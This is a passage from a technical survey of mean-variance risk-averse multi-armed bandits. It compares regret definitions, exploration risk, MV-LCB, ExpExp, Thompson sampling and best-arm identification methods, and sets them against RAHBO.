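The cross terms vanish because the deviations from an arm's own mean add up to zero. The score of the sequence, m − α × variance, is therefore

Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − αsᵢ²) − α Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

Regret is the shortfall from the score that the best arm would have produced over the same rounds. If Δᵢ is the shortfall of arm i and we ignore chance differences between sample and true values, then

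regret per round = Σ wᵢΔᵢ + α Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The first sum is the cost of pulling worse arms, which RAHBO's regret also counts. Sani and colleagues call the second sum exploration risk. It is zero if the learner never switches or if all the arms have the same mean. For two arms it equals αw₁w₂G², where G is the difference between their means. (Sani and colleagues minimise σ² − ρμ, so their regret is the one above divided by α.)

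In the earlier example, someone who tried A three times, B five times and C twice had a cumulative regret of 23.58 at α = 1. The three means are 10, 9.5 and 8, and their weighted variance over the ten trials is 0.50. Exploration risk therefore adds about 5.0, for a total of 28.6.

### Two arms without noise

Sani and colleagues illustrate their definition with one arm that always pays 0 and another that always pays 1. A learner who alternates between them gets 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The variance within each run is 0.25, but every run produces the same sequence. A learner who picks one arm at random and keeps it gets only zeros or only ones, so the variance within each run is zero. But the average reward is 0 in half of all runs and 1 in the other half.

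If the aim is only to minimise variance, the alternating learner has a regret of 0.25 per round, and the learner that keeps a randomly chosen arm has none. At α = 1, the arm with reward 1 is better. The alternating learner then has a regret of 0.75 per round, of which 0.5 comes from pulling the worse arm and 0.25 from exploration risk. The other learner has a regret of either 0 or 1 per round, which averages 0.5.

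### MV-LCB and ExpExp

MV-LCB, which stands for mean-variance lower confidence bound, is optimistic in the same way as RAHBO. In each round it pulls the arm with the highest value of

estimated score + (1 + 5α)√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. In the factor in front of the root, the 1 allows for error in the mean and the 5α for error in the variance. With α = 0 the rule becomes UCB1, a standard bandit method.

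Sani and colleagues set δ = 1/T² in their bound on expected regret. With T = 1,000 and α = 1, the bonus then stays above 1 until an arm has had 249 pulls. All scores lie between 0 and 1 in this case, so the bonus exceeds the largest possible difference between two arms' scores for much of the run.

An arm with shortfall Δ gets on the order of ln T/Δ² pulls before its bonus is too small to make up for its lower score. Its share of the rounds therefore shrinks as T grows, and so do both parts of the regret. Sani and colleagues summarise their bound on regret per round as order log²T/T, but in the theorem the squared logarithm is divided by T², so the bound is of order log T/T. The theorem bounds a simplified regret that uses the true means and variances. The lemma that links this to the regret of an actual run adds a larger term, of order 1/√T.

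The bound also requires a single best arm. If two arms tie for the best score but have different means, MV-LCB pulls each about half the time, and exploration risk stays at αG²/4 per round however long the run lasts. The arms with rewards 0 and 1 tie in this way when the objective is only to minimise variance, and MV-LCB then does no better than alternating between them.

ExpExp (for exploration-exploitation) stops comparing arms after a fixed time. It pulls each arm (T/14)^(2/3) times, then pulls only the arm with the best estimated score until the end. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the test phase takes about 160 rounds. A longer phase would make a wrong choice less likely but would add switching and more pulls of the worse arm. With this length, Sani and colleagues prove that the expected regret per round is at most 2K/T^(1/3) for any set of arms.

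When the aim is only to minimise variance, regret per round cannot exceed 0.25 for rewards between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is uninformative until its bound falls below that level. This takes about 4,100 rounds with two arms and about 1.7 million with 15.

### What the simulations found

Sani and colleagues first ran MV-LCB on two Gaussian arms with means of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 0.05 and 0.25. The aim was to minimise variance, and they averaged the results over 500 runs. The regret and both its parts fell towards zero. An occasional pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the loss because of its higher variance and up to 0.25 because of its different mean, so exploration risk made up a large part of the loss.

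In a second test, they searched a grid of two-arm problems for each algorithm's worst case at each run length. ExpExp's worst-case regret per round kept falling as runs became longer, while MV-LCB's levelled off.

MV-LCB suits a short list of arms with clearly different scores. ExpExp is safer when several arms may have similar scores but different means, though it tests for the same number of rounds even when one arm is obviously best.

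### The limits for any method

Sani and colleagues left open whether a better worst-case rate than T^(−1/3) was possible. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, showed that it was not possible. They use total regret, which is T times the regret per round, so T^(−1/3) per round becomes T^(2/3) in total.

| Case | Method | Regret per round | Total regret |
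|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms with a clear winner | MV-LCB | log T/T | log T |
| Fixed arms with a clear winner | Lower bound | log T/T | log T |
| Worst case | MV-LCB | constant | T |
| Worst case | ExpExp | T^(−1/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Worst case | Lower bound | T^(−1/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Worst case, risk-neutral bandit | Lower bound | T^(−1/2) | √T |

For fixed arms, Vakili and Zhao improve the regret bound for MV-LCB, which they call MV-UCB, from order √T to order log T. They also prove a lower bound for arms whose distributions depend on a single parameter. Any rule that pulls worse arms only rarely on every problem must still pull each worse arm on the order of log T times to rule it out. In the units used here, each of these pulls adds Δ + αG² to the regret, where G is the difference in mean from the best arm. At α = 1, a rare pull of option C adds 2.79, compared with 0.54 under RAHBO's definition,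 and a pull of A adds 7.75 instead of 7.5.

The gap between worst-case regret of √T and T^(2/3) comes from exploration risk. Suppose two arms differ by Δ in score and by a fixed amount in mean. Telling which is better takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls of each. For a risk-neutral learner, each pull of the worse arm adds only Δ to the regret, so the test adds about 1/Δ. Guessing without a test could add TΔ. These two amounts both equal √T when Δ = 1/√T.

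For a learner judged on the whole sequence, each test pull adds a fixed amount of regret because the arms' means differ, however small Δ is. Testing therefore adds regret of about 1/Δ², while playing the worse arm throughout adds TΔ. The two are equal when Δ = T^(−1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the risk-neutral learner, ignoring constants.

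The lower bounds hold even though the optimal strategy may outperform always pulling the best arm. Vakili and Zhao give an example with two rounds, α = 1 and two Gaussian arms. Arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has mean 1 and variance 2.1, so arm 1 has the better score. Pulling arm 1 twice gives an expected total score of −1. A learner who pulls arm 1 first, then switches to arm 2 if the first reward is at least 0.5, gets about −0.66. Switching can help because, after a high first reward, another high reward raises the mean and keeps the two rewards close together. The optimal strategy is hard to find in general, but its advantage over the best single arm is at most a constant when one arm is clearly the best, and of order log T otherwise.

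### Variation across runs

In *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2019) instead measure how much the reward in each round would vary if the learner repeated the whole run many times. They then add up the mean-variance scores of all the rounds. They also describe a third definition, which uses only the variance of the total reward at the end of the run.

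The arms that pay 0 and 1 separate these definitions. For 100 rounds, the variances are:

| Learner's rule | Within one run | One round, across runs | Total reward, across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick one arm at random and keep it | 0 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Toss a coin every round | about 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |

RAHBO's definition counts no variance in any of these cases because neither arm has any noise.

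With two arms, let p be the probability that the learner pulls the worse arm in a given round. By Vakili and colleagues' definition, the regret for that round is

pΔ + αp(1 − p)G².

The second term comes from decision variance, the uncertainty about which arm the learner chooses. It is largest when p = ½. Suppose two arms have almost the same score but different means, and the learner tests both, then keeps the apparent winner. The winner is random, so the learner keeps each arm in about half of all runs. Every later round then adds about αG²/4 to the regret, so total regret grows in proportion to T.

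Vakili and colleagues state a theorem that every rule has a worst-case regret of at least T/(4e), or about 0.09T, counting each unit of variance as 1. The bound is meant to hold even for a learner who sees the rewards of all the arms in every round. When the arms are fixed and one is clearly best, regret of order log T is still possible.

However, the proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that, under any rule, decision variance alone produces the linear loss in at least one of two nearly tied problems. But a learner who always pulls arm 1 has no decision variance in either problem.

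A fixed schedule can avoid linear regret. Suppose the learner alternates between two arms for the first T^(4/5) rounds and estimates arm 1's lead in score. In each later round, the learner pulls arm 1 if the estimated lead is above that round's preset threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly between −T^(−1/5) and T^(−1/5). The estimate has an error of order T^(−2/5), so the choice varies between runs only in rounds whose threshold is close to the true lead, which make up a share of about T^(−1/5). Wrong choices are common only when the lead is small, and each then adds little regret. Apart from logarithmic factors, testing, wrong choices and decision variance each add at most order T^(4/5) to the total regret.

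The two bandit algorithms that Vakili and colleagues analyse, MV-LCB and CB-AE, still incur the linear loss. CB-AE pulls all the remaining arms equally often and drops an arm once its confidence interval shows that another is better. When arms are exactly tied, it usually keeps them all and follows a fixed schedule, so it has almost no decision variance. Its regret becomes linear when the difference in score is around 1/√T, because it then drops an arm in some runs and not in others. In simulations with four arms and up to 10,000 rounds, CB-AE had lower regret than MV-LCB. Under Sani and colleagues' definition, rotating steadily between tied arms would be a disadvantage, because it maximises the variance within a run.

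### Why RAHBO's rate looks better

RAHBO's regret bound is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for squared-exponential kernels. This looks better than the T^(2/3) that no mean-variance bandit method can beat, although RAHBO handles a harder set of options. The two problems differ in four ways:

| | Mean-variance bandit | RAHBO |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A finite list | A finite list or a continuous range |
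| Information shared between similar options | None | Yes, through the kernels |
| Trials per round | One | k repeats |
| Regret from differences in mean between chosen options | Counted | Ignored |

Makarova and colleagues criticise the bandit approach for not using the correlation between similar arms. This matters when there are many arms, because MV-LCB has to pull each one at least once, which is impossible for the catalyst chemists with their tens of thousands of combinations. A bandit learner doesn't need planned repeats, because it collects another reward from an arm each time it returns to it. In a continuous range, RAHBO may never return to exactly the same point, so it repeats each evaluation immediately.

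Only the last row of the table explains the difference in rates. Zimin and colleagues study a finite list of unrelated arms but use a regret like RAHBO's, which adds up each chosen arm's own shortfall. For the mean-variance score, their bound for each worse arm is proportional to ln T/Δ, where Δ is that arm's shortfall. Arms with a shortfall below about √(ln T/T) add at most √(T ln T) to the regret in total, even if the learner pulls only those arms. Together, these bounds give a worst-case regret of order √(KT ln T) for K arms, so bandits also get a √T-type rate when the regret leaves out exploration risk.

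Conversely, RAHBO would lose its √T rate if exploration risk did count. Two options that are far apart behave almost like unrelated arms, even with a kernel. If they were B and C at α = 1.5625, alternating between them for 1,000 rounds would have zero regret by RAHBO's definition but a total regret of about 880 by Sani and colleagues' definition, so the √T rate is for an easier problem.

Zimin and colleagues chose their definition deliberately. They object that comparing whole sequences can punish a learner for switching between equally good arms, which may be undesirable. Whether it is depends on who experiences the results:

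- An investor who dislikes swings in monthly returns experiences the whole sequence. Switching between funds with different average returns adds to the swings, so Sani and colleagues' definition fits.
- A patient in a clinical trial receives one treatment and may not know beforehand which it will be. For that patient, the variance of a single round across runs includes all the uncertainty.
- Someone saving for retirement may care mainly about the final sum, and so about the variance of the total.
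- A scientist at SwissFEL who uses one laser setting for a whole experiment cares about the scatter at that setting. If the next visitor's setting has a different mean, this does the first visitor no harm. RAHBO's definition fits this case, but if the operators changed settings during an experiment, Sani and colleagues' definition would fit better.

An engineer who tests offline needs none of these definitions, only a low simple regret.

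### Thompson sampling for arms

*Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits* (Zhu and Tan, 2020) keeps Sani and colleagues' notion of regret but replaces the optimistic bonus with random draws, an approach Dai and colleagues later used for batches of trials. In each round, the main algorithm, MVTS, draws a plausible mean and a plausible variance for every arm and pulls the arm with the best score. Two simpler versions draw only the mean (MTS) or only the variance (VTS) and use the ordinary estimate for the other.

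Zhu and Tan's theory for MVTS covers Gaussian rewards, which the earlier assumptions excluded. Sani and colleagues assume bounded rewards, and Vakili and Zhao's main theorems assume that the squared deviation of a reward has sub-Gaussian tails. A squared Gaussian has heavier tails than this, which is also an issue for RAHBO's sample variances. Zhu and Tan prove that the regret of MVTS grows like log T for fixed arms. For options B and C at α = 1, their bound is about 4.5 ln T for large T.

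The bound limits the pulls of a worse arm to the larger of two numbers, one of which grows without limit as the means become equal and the other as the variances do. It therefore gives no guarantee for two arms with equal variances, even if their means are far apart. This is probably a limitation of the proof, since the draws of the mean would soon separate such arms.

Zhu and Tan tested the algorithms on 15 Gaussian arms that Sani and colleagues had used, with 30,000 rounds, 500 runs and risk weights from 0.001 to 1,000. MVTS had much lower regret than MV-LCB throughout. As expected, VTS did best at the largest risk weight and MTS at the smallest. Part of MVTS's advantage may come from MV-LCB's wide bonuses, which make it spend many rounds on poor arms.

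They also adapted the method to arms that pay 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Here p determines both the mean and the variance, p(1 − p), so the method only needs to draw a value of p for each arm. Very different arms can still have the same score. At α = 2, arms with p = 0.1 and p = 0.4 both score −0.08, which is worse than the score of 0 for an arm that never pays. If α is 1 or less, the score always rises with p, so the learner can ignore risk. In a test on these arms, Thompson sampling again had lower regret than a confidence-bound method.

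### Other functions of mean and variance

Zimin and colleagues also go beyond the weighted score with φ-LCB, an algorithm that works for any continuous function of the mean and variance. It finds how far an error in the estimates could change the function, then uses that change as the optimistic bonus. Regret grows like log T for every such function, but the constant can be very large. For one steep function they construct, it contains e^(4/Δ), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for a shortfall of 0.1.

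Functions with jumps are harder. Suppose a rule penalises an arm only if its mean is exactly 0.5 and its variance is exactly 0.1. The estimates for such an arm will almost never equal these values, so an optimistic learner keeps treating the arm as free of the penalty.

A cap on the variance also creates a jump, but a learner can handle it if no arm's variance lies exactly on the cap. A second algorithm, φ-LCB2, first pulls each arm until its estimated variance is clearly above or below the cap. The number of pulls grows like 1/e², where e is the distance between the arm's variance and the cap. An arm whose variance is 0.01 from the cap therefore needs a hundred times as many pulls in this phase as one whose variance is 0.1 away.

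### Finding the best arm

Sani and colleagues suggested a version in which only the final choice counts, not the rewards from the trials, so there is no exploration risk. Researchers call this best-arm identification and study two forms of it. With a fixed budget, the learner has a set number of pulls and tries to minimise the chance of a wrong answer. With fixed confidence, the learner tries to stop as early as possible while keeping the chance of a wrong answer below δ (*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2022).

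At very high risk weights, the problem is to find the arm with the lowest variance. *Variance-Optimal Arm Selection* (Khurshid, Ghatak and Abdulla, 2025) studies how to find the arm with the highest variance, which interests buyers of call options, and notes that its results extend to the lowest. Its fixed-budget method divides the pulls into log₂K stages, where K is the number of arms, and drops half of the remaining arms after each stage. The chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially as the budget grows, at a rate that matches the paper's lower bound.

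*Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification* (Hou, Tan and Zhong, 2023) presents a method for a user who would rather cap the variance than choose a risk weight. The method, VA-LUCB, works in the fixed-confidence setting and finds the arm with the highest mean among those with variance below a threshold. The number of pulls it needs is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible.

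*Risk-Averse Best Arm Set Identification with Fixed Budget and Fixed Confidence* (Nonaga, Tabata and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that returns a set of arms instead of one. The method drops an arm only if another has both a higher mean and a better mean-variance score. At α = 1, this leaves A and B, because B beats C on both counts. The set always includes every arm that would be best at some risk weight between 0 and α, so the user can choose the exact weight later. It can also include arms that are not best at any weight, such as the option with mean 8.7 and variance 0.6 at α = 3.

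Their algorithm, RAMGapE, identifies the arm whose place in the set is most uncertain and the arm that contributes most to that uncertainty. It pulls whichever of the two has been pulled less often. The same rule works for both forms of the problem, and only the stopping condition changes. In experiments on artificial problems, it was more accurate than existing methods and needed fewer samples.

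The guarantee is much more conservative. For ten arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the fixed-budget bound reaches 95% confidence only after about 149,000 pulls. Nonaga and colleagues acknowledge that the mean-variance score can miss rare disasters when rewards are skewed, and leave tail-based measures to future work.

*EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (Ahmadipour and Garivier, 2025) uses such a measure, the entropic value-at-risk. At level p, it is the largest value of C(a) − ln(1/p)/a over all degrees of risk aversion a, where C(a) is the certainty equivalent for a person with exponential utility and risk aversion a.

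At the 5% level, this gives about 7.1 for option B and −7 for option D, the one with the rare disaster. The mean-variance score could not distinguish these two options, and the conditional value-at-risk at the same level ranked D first. Ahmadipour and Garivier give a fixed-confidence method for any rewards between 0 and 1. As the tolerated chance of error shrinks, the number of pulls the method needs approaches their lower bound. The learner has to solve a complex convex optimisation problem and a simpler non-convex one, whereas the mean-variance score needs only a sample mean and a sample variance.
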